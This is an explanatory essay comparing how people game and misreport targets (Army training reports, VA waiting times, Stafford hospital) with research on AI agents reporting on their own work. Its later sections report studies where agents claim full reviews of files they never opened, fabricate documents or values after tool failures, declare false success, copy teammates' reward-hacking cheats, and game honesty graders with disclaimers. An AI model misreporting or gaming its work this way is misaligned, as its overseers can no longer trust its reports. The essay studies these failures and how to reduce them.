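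Suppose ten company commanders each know that the training reports are false, and each would like to report an honest 85 percent. A commander gains 20 points from telling the truth. He loses 5 if the others also tell the truth, but 50 if he is alone, because he then looks like the only one who failed. If he sees a 30 percent chance that the others will join him, he expects to lose 36.5 points on average, more than the 20 he would gain, so he reports 100 percent.

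Now suppose their general tells all ten, in the same room, that she knows the reports are false and used to sign them herself. They learn nothing new about the training, but each knows the others heard her. If that raises the chance that the others will report honestly too to 80 percent, the average penalty for honesty falls to 14, and each commander tells the truth. Telling each of them privately would have had much less effect. An officer quoted by Wong and Gerras worried, like these commanders, that if he truthfully reported 85 percent he would be "the only guy that didn't do it."

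This explains the silence among commanders of equal rank better than the silence at the top. The Pentagon officers already knew that units sent false data, and many of the units were probably aware of this. An open admission was still unwelcome because somebody would have had to act on it. A general who acknowledges false reports has to punish the people who wrote them or drop some of the requirements, and every requirement has a sponsor who thinks it is important. Wong and Gerras argue that leaving junior officers to choose which requirements to skip spares senior leaders an argument with the sponsors and gives the Army plausible deniability if something goes wrong.

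Raising the problem of inaccurate reporting publicly once may not be enough. As early as 1970, a War College study found that it was "rampant throughout the Army." Wong and Gerras recommend that leaders talk about the problem. They also want the Army to cut the number of requirements, check compliance by sampling or auditing instead of asking for signatures, and sometimes accept a report of 85 percent compliance.

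A leader can believe that gaming is common and still not know where it is happening. VA headquarters acknowledged in 2010 that hospitals gamed their waiting times, but each hospital was supposed to certify every year that it followed the rules. Manchester's regional director wrote a blog post in 2012 about the need for measures that staff could not game. He later told investigators that he knew the pressure to meet numbers led to "unfortunate things," but that he had not seen leaders pressing people to manipulate data and had not known about the practices at Manchester.

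### Good ratings at Stafford

Leaders may also hear warnings but give them too little weight because other evidence looks reassuring. Between 2005 and 2008, patients at the main hospital in Stafford, England, suffered appalling care. During those years, the hospital's board won foundation trust status, which the health service gave to organizations that passed a special assessment. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), led by the barrister Robert Francis, found that the board had not listened enough to patients and staff or made sure known problems were corrected. The board had focused on national targets for access to care, on its finances and on becoming a foundation trust.

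The regional health authority and the health department scrutinized the hospital's application, and the regulator of foundation trusts assessed it. The hospital appeared largely to meet the standards of the Healthcare Commission, which inspected hospitals. Local scrutiny committees noticed no systemic failure. The truth came out partly through the hospital's death rates but mainly because a determined group of patients and relatives kept complaining.

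Francis blamed, among other things, a culture that gave more weight to good news about the service than to signs of trouble. He also found that the agencies didn't share their concerns and tended to assume that monitoring or intervening was someone else's job.

A board can learn little more from several good ratings than from one if they all rest on the same evidence. Suppose a board thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its hospital's care is poor. It also thinks that a well-run hospital passes an inspection 90 percent of the time and a badly run one 60 percent. One pass lowers the estimated chance of poor care to 14 percent, and four independent passes lower it to 5 percent. But if all four inspectors read the same documents and none visits a ward, the last three passes add no information, and the estimate should stay at 14 percent.

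Stafford is a less clear case of gaming than the VA. Francis's main complaint was that the hospital pursued its targets at the expense of patients, which can happen without anyone falsifying records. The directors gave more weight to good news, but this doesn't show whether they suspected the truth and avoided it or sincerely thought the complaints were exceptional.

The same failures recur in British inquiries. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Recognising and Responding to Early Warning Signs in Public Sector Bodies* (2025) drew on the inquiries into the Grenfell Tower fire, infected blood products and the Post Office's faulty accounting software, among others. It found that public bodies had failed to listen to staff and the public, to learn from similar incidents, and to notice when separate concerns pointed to the same risk. Board oversight was often ineffective, and cultures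 were commonly defensive. *Public sector leaders must advocate for ‘speak-up’ culture* (Markson, 2025) quotes the committee's view that leadership is "the most important factor" in dealing with problems promptly.

The Committee on Standards in Public Life offered 20 points for reflection instead of firm recommendations. In a blog post, it says that leaders must realize they have a problem, act on it, work out the wider lessons and make sure the lessons stick. The VA knew by 2008 that it had a problem and had acted by 2010, so advice about speaking up would not have addressed much of what went wrong there. It lacked a way to make the change last while the target gave staff a reason to keep gaming.

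### How far to trust an inquiry

Most of what outsiders know about leaders and gaming comes from inquiries, which judge old warnings with hindsight. The committee's list of common failures also comes from inquiries into bodies that failed. If, for example, 90 percent of those bodies had a defensive culture and 80 percent of bodies that didn't fail had one too, a defensive culture would be a weak warning sign.

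An inquiry's findings also depend on who commissions it and what they ask. The health secretary who set up Francis's first inquiry into Stafford did not ask him to examine the regulators or the health department, so he could say little about their role and recommended a second inquiry to examine it. A new government then set the second inquiry's terms, which covered January 2005 to March 2009, when that government's opponents had been in power. The VA's audit of itself is more believable than one might expect, at least where it calls the 14-day target a failure of leadership, because the VA's leaders had no obvious reason to invent that.

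Witnesses may also give accounts that serve their own interests. At Tucson, one manager after another told investigators that they were not aware of any gaming, but managers who knew about it would have had reason to say the same. A scheduler also benefits from saying "Everybody did it, and we thought it was allowed." A Durham employee who admitted that before 2010 she had routinely taught others to use the next available date is easier to believe, because she was admitting her own part in it. Honest witnesses can also be wrong. One Durham scheduler said that she had interrupted a class in June 2013 because the trainer was teaching the trick. She couldn't identify a photograph of the person she had named as the trainer, and she later said the class had been in May 2012.

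The hardest problem to correct is that only exposed cases get an inquiry. Suppose gaming occurs at 100 organizations and the leaders of 50 find out. Forty of those leaders stop it quietly, and ten let it continue. At the other 50, it continues because the leaders don't know. If a tenth of the continuing cases become scandals, there will be six inquiries, five of them into organizations whose leaders didn't know. Someone who read the six reports would conclude that leaders seldom know, although half of them did. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since a leaked memo proving that the boss knew makes a scandal more likely.

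The VA audit and the Army study avoid part of this problem because the auditors visited every VA hospital, not just the suspicious ones, and Wong and Gerras did not start from a scandal over training reports. Neither study shows how often senior leaders in general know about gaming. But a single dated document can disprove the claim that nobody at headquarters knew, and Schoenhard wrote his four years before the VA scandal.

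## Do AI agents report their own failures to those above them?

The VA's investigators had to work out what schedulers had done from interviews and appointment records. An AI agent usually leaves a much fuller record, though the person it works for may never read it. An agent is a program built around a language model. It works through a task in many steps, such as opening files, searching and running other software, without a person approving each step. When it stops, it writes a report.

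Suppose the clinic chain's chief executive gives an agent the 200 appointment requests that one clinic received last month and asks it to compare each with the phone log. The agent's software saves a transcript of every step, which might run to hundreds of pages, but she reads only the final message, "All 200 requests checked, no discrepancies." If the agent opened just 120 of the requests, she could find that out only from the transcript, and reading it would use up the time she meant to save. Like the clinic manager, the agent writes the report on its own work.

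### Comparing the report with the run

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, started from research on employees who mislead their superiors and asked whether agents do something similar. They define "agentic upward deception" with a function Φ that judges success. It takes the user's goal g and either the final report R or the trajectory τ, the full record of the run, and gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Deception occurs when

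Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

Each side can only be 0 or 1, so this happens only when the report describes a success and the run was a failure. The message about 200 requests meets the definition. If the agent had written "I checked 120 of 200," both sides would be 0 and there would be no deception. The definition does not include intent, so an agent that misreported its work by mistake would also count as deceptive.

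Guo and colleagues wrote 200 tasks in areas such as medicine and law and made each one go wrong by breaking the tool for reading files, supplying a file without the necessary facts, or asking for a document that did not exist. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When agents could not open the file they needed, they did not report the failure in anywhere from 27.5 percent of runs (GPT-4.1) to 97.5 percent (Kimi K2). When they had to download a nonexistent document, they made one up, saved it and presented it as real in 45 percent of runs on average. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it labeled them as synthetic, so Guo and colleagues counted it as honest.

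Newer models have since superseded all eleven, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The factors that changed the rates may be more lasting. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed form, such as one option from a list, which discouraged agents from reporting that they could not open the file. Removing this requirement cut unreported failures from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for a DeepSeek model, and by 22.5 and 35 percentage points for two others. Telling the same three models not to guess and to report anything unusual cut deceptive answers from 64 to 25 percent, from 83 to 50 percent and from 78 to 30 percent.

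### Reviews that skip files

All of those tasks were rigged so that the agent would fail. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used tasks that an agent could finish. They asked agents to review a set of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready for release, and made sure all the files would fit in the model's working memory. In the prompt, they also asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review.

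They define overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's transcript shows it did not do. Their measure was lenient, because it counted a whole file as read if a single line unique to that file appeared in the transcript. Even so, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap.

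| Model | Runs with a file left unread | Of those: claimed a full review | Did not disclose the gap | Admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
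| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

The models gave misleading reports in between 59 percent (Claude Opus 5) and 96 percent (GPT-5.6-luna) of their incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually didn't mention what it had left unfinished. Gemini's figures come from only 40 runs, because it refused the three tasks that involved code.

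These claims could do damage. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, at 77 percent, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

The 67.9 percent comes from only five scenarios and is not a rate for agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large, tangled sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the scenarios by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker.

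### Lookups that return nothing usable

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied a much smaller task. A model had to look up one fact, such as an account balance, in a fictional company system that always returned something useless. One result was marked "ok" but contained only "#Zx!!" where the balance should have been. The model was honest if it reported that the result was unreadable, and dishonest if it made up a balance or declined by inventing a rule against sharing balances.

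The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, responded dishonestly in about 10 percent of cases under a neutral prompt. The rate was 14 percent under a prompt telling it to base its answer on the tool's result, and 25 percent under the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents. Three other models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) went through part of the experiment, and they also fabricated more often when the prompt told them to rely on the tool.

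The dishonest share depended far more on whether the system flagged the failure than on the prompt. When the system marked the result as an error, the share was zero under the second prompt and at most 1.2 percent under any of the four prompts that Sethi and colleagues broke down by type of failure. When the system marked the result "ok" but the value was missing or spoiled, the share reached 45 percent for one type of failure.

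Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction to the prompt. Before answering, the model had to write a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, and the instruction listed what counted as a failure. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. They fell only to 6.5 percent when the model was told to check the result but was not given a way to declare failure. None of the nine agent frameworks the researchers audited included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

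The same instruction made less difference under other prompts, cutting the rate from 28 to 6 percent with CrewAI's and from 12 to 6 percent with another framework's. Every lookup in the benchmark returned an unusable result, so these figures don't show how often the instruction would make a model report a failure when the lookup had worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also considerably older than the models in Smyth and colleagues' study.

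### A day in a simulated office

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven newer models on work more like an employee's. Each agent spent a simulated day in a job, with mail and files to use and other AI models playing its colleagues. A language model graded the agent's actions against a checklist. The models were Astra 6.2, Astra 6, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon, Muse Wonder 1.0, Grok 4.7, Kimi K3.1, DeepSeek 4.1, Hy4 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

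On average they passed 80 percent of the checks on honesty, and the three strongest set-ups passed 89 percent. Many of these checks concern status reports. To pass, an agent must describe causes and finished steps only as far as the evidence supports. A separate group of checks asks for clear answers even when they are unwelcome. Barres and colleagues don't give a pass rate for either of these narrower skills, but they do count what went wrong in about 6,200 failed checks:

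- In 368 the agent stated a guess as fact.
- In 133 it reported a step as done before it was done.
- In 122 it blurred a hard answer into a maybe, rather like the regional director who wrote of "some inconsistencies in data entry."
- In 532 it failed to tell someone who needed to know.

False reports of finished work were therefore only about 2 percent of the failures. This figure can't be compared directly with Smyth and colleagues' 80 percent, which is a share of incomplete reviews. The office tasks were designed to be easy to finish, so the agents had less unfinished work to hide. Many of the messages also went to customers and colleagues rather than to a boss.

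This study also had people do the agents' job and face the same honesty checks. The professionals passed 72 percent, the average agent 81 percent and the best agent 92 percent. The average agent's lead was too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison is also unfair to the people, who were new to the company and worked on a clock running eight times faster than normal. They also had an AI assistant on about two-thirds of the workdays. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that agents are less honest than people about everyday work.

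### Why training could reward a false report

Human subordinates keep quiet out of fear, ambition, loyalty or a sense that speaking up is futile. An agent has no career to protect, and nobody can dismiss it in front of its colleagues. But developers train most agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing but false report that the work is finished, training rewards both.

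Suppose a grader reads only the final message. It gives 1 point to a review that seems complete, 0.4 to one that admits a gap, and 0 to one it catches falsely claiming to be complete. If it catches 20 percent of false claims, a false claim scores 0.8 on average, twice as much as an admission. The grader would have to catch more than 60 percent of false claims for an admission to score higher on average.

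Smyth and colleagues think something like this could explain their results, though they did not test it. They also suggest a more innocent explanation, that the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Training would then not have distinguished doing the work from reporting it, and the difference would appear only later, on long and tedious tasks. Guo and colleagues add that a tool's error message is often one line among many, and that nothing in the training may have taught the model to stop when it sees one.

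Some direct evidence suggests that training affects models' honesty. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about what earns a reward. Some copies believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership demanded honesty, and others believed the reverse. Copies from early in reinforcement learning broke an explicit promise 40 percent of the time under one belief and 24 percent under the other. The gap was much larger for copies from late in training, and those that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke the promise only 9 percent of the time. The pattern was similar in a task where the model could succeed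 only by reporting false numbers.

The late copies had become more sensitive to what they predicted the grader would reward, as well as less honest, which made them uncomfortably similar to an ambitious subordinate. It is less certain whether most agents learn this. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers developers a way to check in advance whether training on a reward will lead a model to make claims it can't support, but its experiments used only small open models.

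The obvious fix is to reward models for admitting failure, and OpenAI tried this by training a model on impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models came out later, and when they left a review incomplete, their reports were misleading 93.6 percent of the time. This doesn't prove that the fix failed, because Smyth and colleagues did not test o3 for comparison and their tasks were possible to finish. But a model could easily learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped early.

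Rewarding admissions too much causes a different problem. If the grader gave 0.9 for admitting a gap, an agent would lose very little by skipping most of the files and admitting it. Levitt and Snyder's payment for honest warnings similarly rewards lazy managers. According to *CheatBench* (2026), Anthropic rolled back a training run partly because agents had learned to game an honesty reward with excessive disclaimers. If an agent attaches a warning to everything, the chief executive can't tell which warnings matter.

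### Deceiving, guessing and failing to notice

The message "All 200 requests checked" could be false for three reasons. The agent may have registered that 80 requests were unread and reported 200 anyway, which is deception. It may have had no information about the last 80 and treated them as if they were like the rest, which is guessing. Or the system may have sent it a file that was cut off after 120 entries, which it treated as the whole list. The chief executive gets the same false message in all three cases, but each case needs a different remedy.

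Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, explain how to tell whether a false report is also dishonest. Suppose an agent runs several software tests, one fails, and the agent reports that all of them passed. The log proves that the report is false. To call it dishonest, an investigator also needs evidence of the model's judgment when it wrote the report, such as a line in its original reasoning noting that a test had failed. Without that evidence, Xiao and colleagues would call the verdict "inconclusive." The reasoning may leave out what mattered, and asking the model afterwards may produce a new judgment instead of revealing the original one.

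By that standard, most of the evidence is inconclusive. Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoid judging intent. Their transcripts show that evidence of the unread files was available to the model, but not whether the model took it into account. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This counts against simple miscounting, which could more easily explain overlooking a file or two than nine-tenths of the material, though those agents could still have been guessing.

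Guo and colleagues come closer to showing deception. In some runs, the agent's log contained a line such as "Dose found: None," and the agent then reported a specific dose. It is also hard to make up a document and save it under the requested name by accident. But they chose ten runs to illustrate the problem, and nobody has counted how many of the others showed the same behavior.

Sethi and colleagues' results suggest that their model mostly failed to detect failures. A model that was hiding failures would presumably also hide the ones marked as errors, and theirs almost never did. They also count some fairly harmless replies as "dishonest". For example, answering that the balance was "#Zx!!" counted as a fabrication, although few readers would believe it.

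Coding agents often seem to check their work too little before reporting success. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent changed a database, passed two relevant tests and reported that all tasks were complete. The code skipped a required step in a situation that the tests evidently did not cover, and the agent may well have relied on those tests. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims of success with the actual state of the apps they were using. On one set of tasks, false claims of success made up 76 percent of failures among agents that explicitly signaled completion. These claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared success after barely looking around. If agents were mainly covering up trouble, one would expect more of them on hard tasks.

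CoworkerBench's labels separate guesses from premature reports and softened answers. Softened answers count as failures because the agent supposedly knew the hard truth, but the only basis for that claim is another language model's reading of the transcript.

### Is this the human problem again?

Like staff reporting to a senior leader, an AI agent reporting on its own work writes the only account that the person above will read, and it has an interest in a good result, or at least behaves as though it does. The two cases are less alike in other respects.

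How often AI agents report their own failures depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 5 reported 41 percent of its gaps and GPT-5.6-luna reported 4 percent. Organizations differ too, but rewording a form does not make the clinic manager who fills it in more candid. The VA's self-certification by hospital directors was rather like Sethi and colleagues' status line, but it did not stop the gaming. The status line worked because the model seems to have had no reason to hide a failure once the prompt gave it a place to report one, whereas the hospitals had a target to meet.

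In simple lookups, a clear failure signal and an instruction to report it remove much of the problem, an effect with no close human parallel. Some of the problem remains in longer work. The broken tools in Guo and colleagues' tasks also returned error messages, but many agents still gave an answer without mentioning the errors. Even when explicitly told to report problems, the three models they retested stayed deceptive in 25 to 50 percent of cases. Smyth and colleagues' prompts asked agents to state the scope of their reviews, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. Training may have given those agents something closer to a motive, or they may have needed a more specific question.

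It is also unclear how people would do on the same tests, because nobody has asked human reviewers to read a large, dull set of files and then counted how many admitted to skipping some. The Army officers who certified training that nobody had completed suggest that at least some reviewers would hide what they had skipped.

The chief executive can check the agent in a way she can't check the clinic manager, because the agent's transcript normally survives its report. Using the notebook destroyed the record of the true waits. Agents can tamper with transcripts, though. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the independent evaluator METR of agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, in which at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked steps. In ordinary work, a status line wouldn't obviously help with the 80 unread requests, because no tool failed and the agent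 just stopped opening them. But a few lines of software could count the requests it opened and print "120 of 200" above its message.

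## Would AI in the reporting chain filter more or less?

Suppose the clinic chain replaces its regional directors and chief operating officer in the reporting line with AI agents. Each clinic manager still writes a page a month. An agent in each region condenses ten of those pages into one, and a senior agent condenses the four regional pages into the page the chief executive reads. This is an AI-mediated reporting chain, one in which AI systems do some of the work reported on, or write, summarize or relay the reports.

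Some people would welcome it. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), researchers asked workers and managers to imagine AI "clones" of managers. Participants hoped that the clones would carry feedback upward impartially, and one manager said that messages passed through people were "less likely to be impartial." Their answers are good evidence of what people dislike about human chains, but not of how AI systems behave. The argument behind the hope goes roughly like this:

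1. An AI system has no career at stake, so it lacks a person's reasons for hiding bad news.
2. It leaves a complete log, so anyone can check what it received and what it passed on.
3. It can read far more than a person can, so the company needs fewer levels.
4. A leader can put the same question to it many times.
5. So more bad news reaches the leader.

### No career at stake

A regional AI agent has no bonus to protect, and it can copy very accurately. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had AI agents pass along briefs that each contained twelve invented facts, such as who was in charge of a task. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and had to reissue the whole brief. With a strong model, at least 97 percent of the facts survived six relays in each of the five message formats, compared with 61 to 82 percent with a small model.

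But the people at the bottom of the clinic chain still have careers to protect. If the scheduler and the clinic manager each pass on a warning with probability 0.7, it reaches the regional agent only 49 percent of the time. Replacing the two people above them with AI agents that pass on every warning would raise the chief executive's chance of hearing it from 24 percent to 49 percent, so she would still miss about half the warnings.

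An AI agent can also soften a report when it faces no penalty. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of five agents write business reports on 43 laptops. Two teams with the same models and data covered each laptop. In one team, a manager agent could send work back for revision up to twice, while in the other it could only comment. Workers faced no penalty for ignoring the manager, but reports from teams whose manager could reject work still contained 53 percent more hedging words, such as "may" and "could." The first drafts hardly differed between the two kinds of team, so the extra hedging was added during revision. The typical revised draft kept 88 percent of the earlier one and added qualifications.

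The revisions didn't make the reports more accurate, since nearly all of them already had every checkable specification right. A panel of AI judges found the revised reports less useful, while two people who compared 20 pairs had no clear preference. Some of the extra hedging may have been justified, because counting hedging words can't separate honest doubt from evasion. Agachan and colleagues infer that a manager's power to reject work helps only when the manager can verify something, though they did not test this. If they are right, a regional agent that sends back a clinic's report but can't check the waiting times may get a vaguer report.

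Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, compare a supervising agent to an employer who can't observe how hard an employee works. Each agent below the supervisor works with text that the supervisor never sees. If that agent's goals also differ from the supervisor's, the result is "agency loss," the gap between the outcome the supervisor wanted and the one it got. In almost any chain of agents, some information is hidden from the supervisor. The evidence that agents' goals differ comes partly from simulations in which models faced replacement, a situation very different from condensing clinic reports. However, Guo and colleagues saw agents hide failures in more ordinary tasks.

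Agents also pick up bad practices from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. Only 7 percent cheated when working alone, but 94 percent cheated when they could see a shared record in which a teammate's cheat was labeled "accepted." In their written reasoning, agents often cited the acceptance as the reason.

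This resembles the way the trainee at the clinic learns the pending list as a normal procedure. An agent that finds the notebook in last year's approved reports may pass over it in the same way. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw one in the record cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before the system had accepted the cheat, with 20 percent of agents still cheating, but 82 percent cheated when the warning came after acceptance.

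Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6-luna, and the results for other models varied a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. None of these models had a career, yet they behaved differently, so the lack of one evidently doesn't determine how an agent will behave.

### Complete logs

A log helps only if somebody uses it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88 percent of those cases (about 63 percent of all the failures) no agent acted on it.

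In one example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a file was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner," sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The problem would have been obvious to anyone who read the log.

An AI model did the annotation for this study, which covered only failures and so has the same hindsight problem as an inquiry.

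It also matters whether the log covers what agents do or only what they write. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, simulated a trading firm in which a manager agent reviewed two traders in writing and divided capital between them. The manager explicitly threatened to take capital away in only 0.3 percent of its messages. But when the traders' ranking had consequences, the average gap between their shares rose from 0.55 to 0.85, out of a total of 2.0. Someone who read only the messages would have missed the change. The simulation used one fairly old model, but the advice to log actions as well as messages seems sound for any model.

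Even a perfect log of the agents' work would start only when information reaches them. The regional agent's log would show exactly how it handled the clinic manager's 95 percent figure, but it would contain nothing about the notebook.

### Fewer levels

Lee (2026), in *AI agents need middle managers too*, argues that when moving and reconciling corporate information becomes cheap, the jobs built around those tasks have to change. The clinic chain could go further and have one agent read all forty pages. The transmission model suggests that removing a level should help, and He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, finds the same for agents. If N findings enter a chain with k levels of summarizing, the expected number that reach the top is

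Y = Cᵏ × N^(1 − δ).

From the logs of working research agents, He estimates that a single finding has a 0.57 chance (C) of surviving one summarizing step, and that δ, which measures how much findings crowd each other out, is 0.34. If each of the forty clinics sends one finding, one agent reading everything would pass on about 6.5 of them, while the chain with regional and senior agents would pass on about 3.7.

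The single level does better, but it still loses most of the findings. An agent that reads everything has more to keep track of, and in He's data an agent that found four times as many sources carried only 2.3 times as many forward. These figures probably overstate the risk of losing warnings, because they come from web searches, where many results deserve to be ignored, and they count a result as lost if the agent's next step did not mention it.

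Extra levels can also help contain errors, because an error in a subordinate agent's working text can disappear when that agent finishes, while one in the top agent's text stays for the rest of the run. Weighing this benefit against the lost findings, He puts the best number of levels at two or three for the systems measured.

A middle level can also add information. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves, for a simple model, that only relaying a signal through imperfect channels always weakens it, and that intermediate steps help only if they bring in new evidence. A regional director brings in new evidence by phoning a clinic or noticing a full waiting room, and the company loses that evidence if it replaces the director with an agent that only reads reports. Uzzi (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*, similarly worries that leaders who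 use AI to remove bottlenecks may also lose dissent and competing views.

### Asking again

A regional director who gets the same question five times will start to wonder what answer the boss wants, but a fresh copy of an AI agent has no record of the earlier questions. If the agent misses a warning in 30 percent of readings by chance, it will miss it in all of three separate readings only 2.7 percent of the time. But asking again won't help if the agent always treats the phrase "pending list" as harmless office jargon.

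Real agents seem to fall somewhere in between. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviewers' findings overlapped by 52 percent when both were the same model and by 37 to 46 percent when they were different models. So a second review by the same model found new problems, and one by a different model found somewhat more.

Asking repeatedly also gives a leader more reports to choose from. Suppose each report has a 20 percent chance of leaving out the warning about the notebook. If the chief executive asks five times, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one report will leave it out, and she can send that one to the board.

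### What summaries leave out

One argument that AI would filter more is that it tends to drop doubts and qualifications. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news article through 100 AI agents in a row, telling each to "share the important parts." About nine of the 26 details they tracked survived. About half the hedged statements were lost after one relay, while place names always survived. People who read texts that had been through such chains found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

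The relays also made some text sound less certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten versions of one text, ranging from very tentative to absurdly confident. All ten converged on the same moderate tone, and the overconfident versions changed the most. A leader whose clinic managers exaggerate might be slightly better off. But a tentative warning and an established fact would sound equally certain by the time they reached her, so she couldn't tell which one needed checking.

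The instructions explain much of the difference between this result and Zeng's. Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents were told to pick out what was important, while Zeng's were told to reissue everything. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) makes a similar point about an earlier experiment in which AI agents passed on rumors faithfully. The experiment's designers had told the agents to be as accurate as possible, so the result reflected that instruction rather than how agents naturally behave. A company can tell its agents to keep everything, but that would leave a forty-page report at forty pages. The chief executive wants one page, so somebody has to decide what to leave out.

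*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a system in which one agent interviewed a person, another extracted the content, and a third answered questions about it. Each handoff lost or distorted something. The system also presented stated facts, reasonable inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence. This can lead to what *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) calls confidence laundering, where a shaky judgment arrives in a tidy format and the next agent treats it as settled.

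*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) adds some evidence from real workplaces by analyzing clinicians' feedback on software that drafts medical notes. Clinicians complained that notes left out symptoms or treatment plans, and that some contained invented details. People send feedback mostly when something has gone wrong, so the feedback can't show how often these errors happen.

The study is also a small example of AI summarizing staff complaints, because the researchers had a language model condense all the feedback. The summary included the bad news that "many" notes omitted details and "some" contained fabrications, but a hospital director reading it couldn't tell whether ten clinicians had complained or two hundred.

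AI could also affect which staff are heard. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compares more than 600 workplace emails and finds that AI-written ones are mostly formal and empathetic, while people's emails vary more. AI judges preferred the AI-written emails. If the regional agent shares this preference, it might give a scheduler's blunt note about a notebook less weight than the clinic manager's polished page. The study did not test how AI treats warnings, however.

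### How senior agents handle reports from below

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the step at which a senior agent turns other people's material into a decision or report. The researchers ran eight models through 12,392 episodes based on real cases from three institutions. In each, the rules give the senior person a duty toward the material from below, and the researchers planted something that would show whether the agent had met that duty.

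| Senior role | What the researchers planted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A judge, who should verify what lawyers assert | A false procedural fact in one side's argument, with the correct fact in the record | The ruling repeated the false fact in 2.9% of cases |
| The chairs of a scientific conference, who should weigh reviewers' arguments | Three vague reviews against one detailed review, with the majority opposing the conference's actual decision | The decision followed the majority in 20% to 71% of cases, depending on the model |
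| The chair of a parliamentary committee, who should relay evidence faithfully | Two limitations attached to a witness's main claim, such as a small sample or a short period | Reports dropped both limitations from 20% to 65% of the claims they cited, depending on the model |

The agents typically opened every file, so unread files can't explain much of this.

The court result is the most encouraging. It suggests a senior agent would seldom repeat a false figure if it also had the correct one, though the models may have remembered some of these well-known cases from training. But under the ordinary prompt, only 9 percent of rulings pointed out the lawyer's error. If an agent uses the right waiting time without mentioning that a clinic sent the wrong one, the chief executive won't learn about the gaming.

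The conference figures should be discounted somewhat, because models that read only the paper, with no reviews, still disagreed with the historical decision 31 percent of the time, and that decision may not have been right. A majority of vague reviews raised the disagreement rate by about 17 percentage points across the eight models, though the increase ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 47 points for GLM-5.3. A chief executive could reasonably worry that a senior agent would believe three bland reports saying all is well over one detailed report of a notebook.

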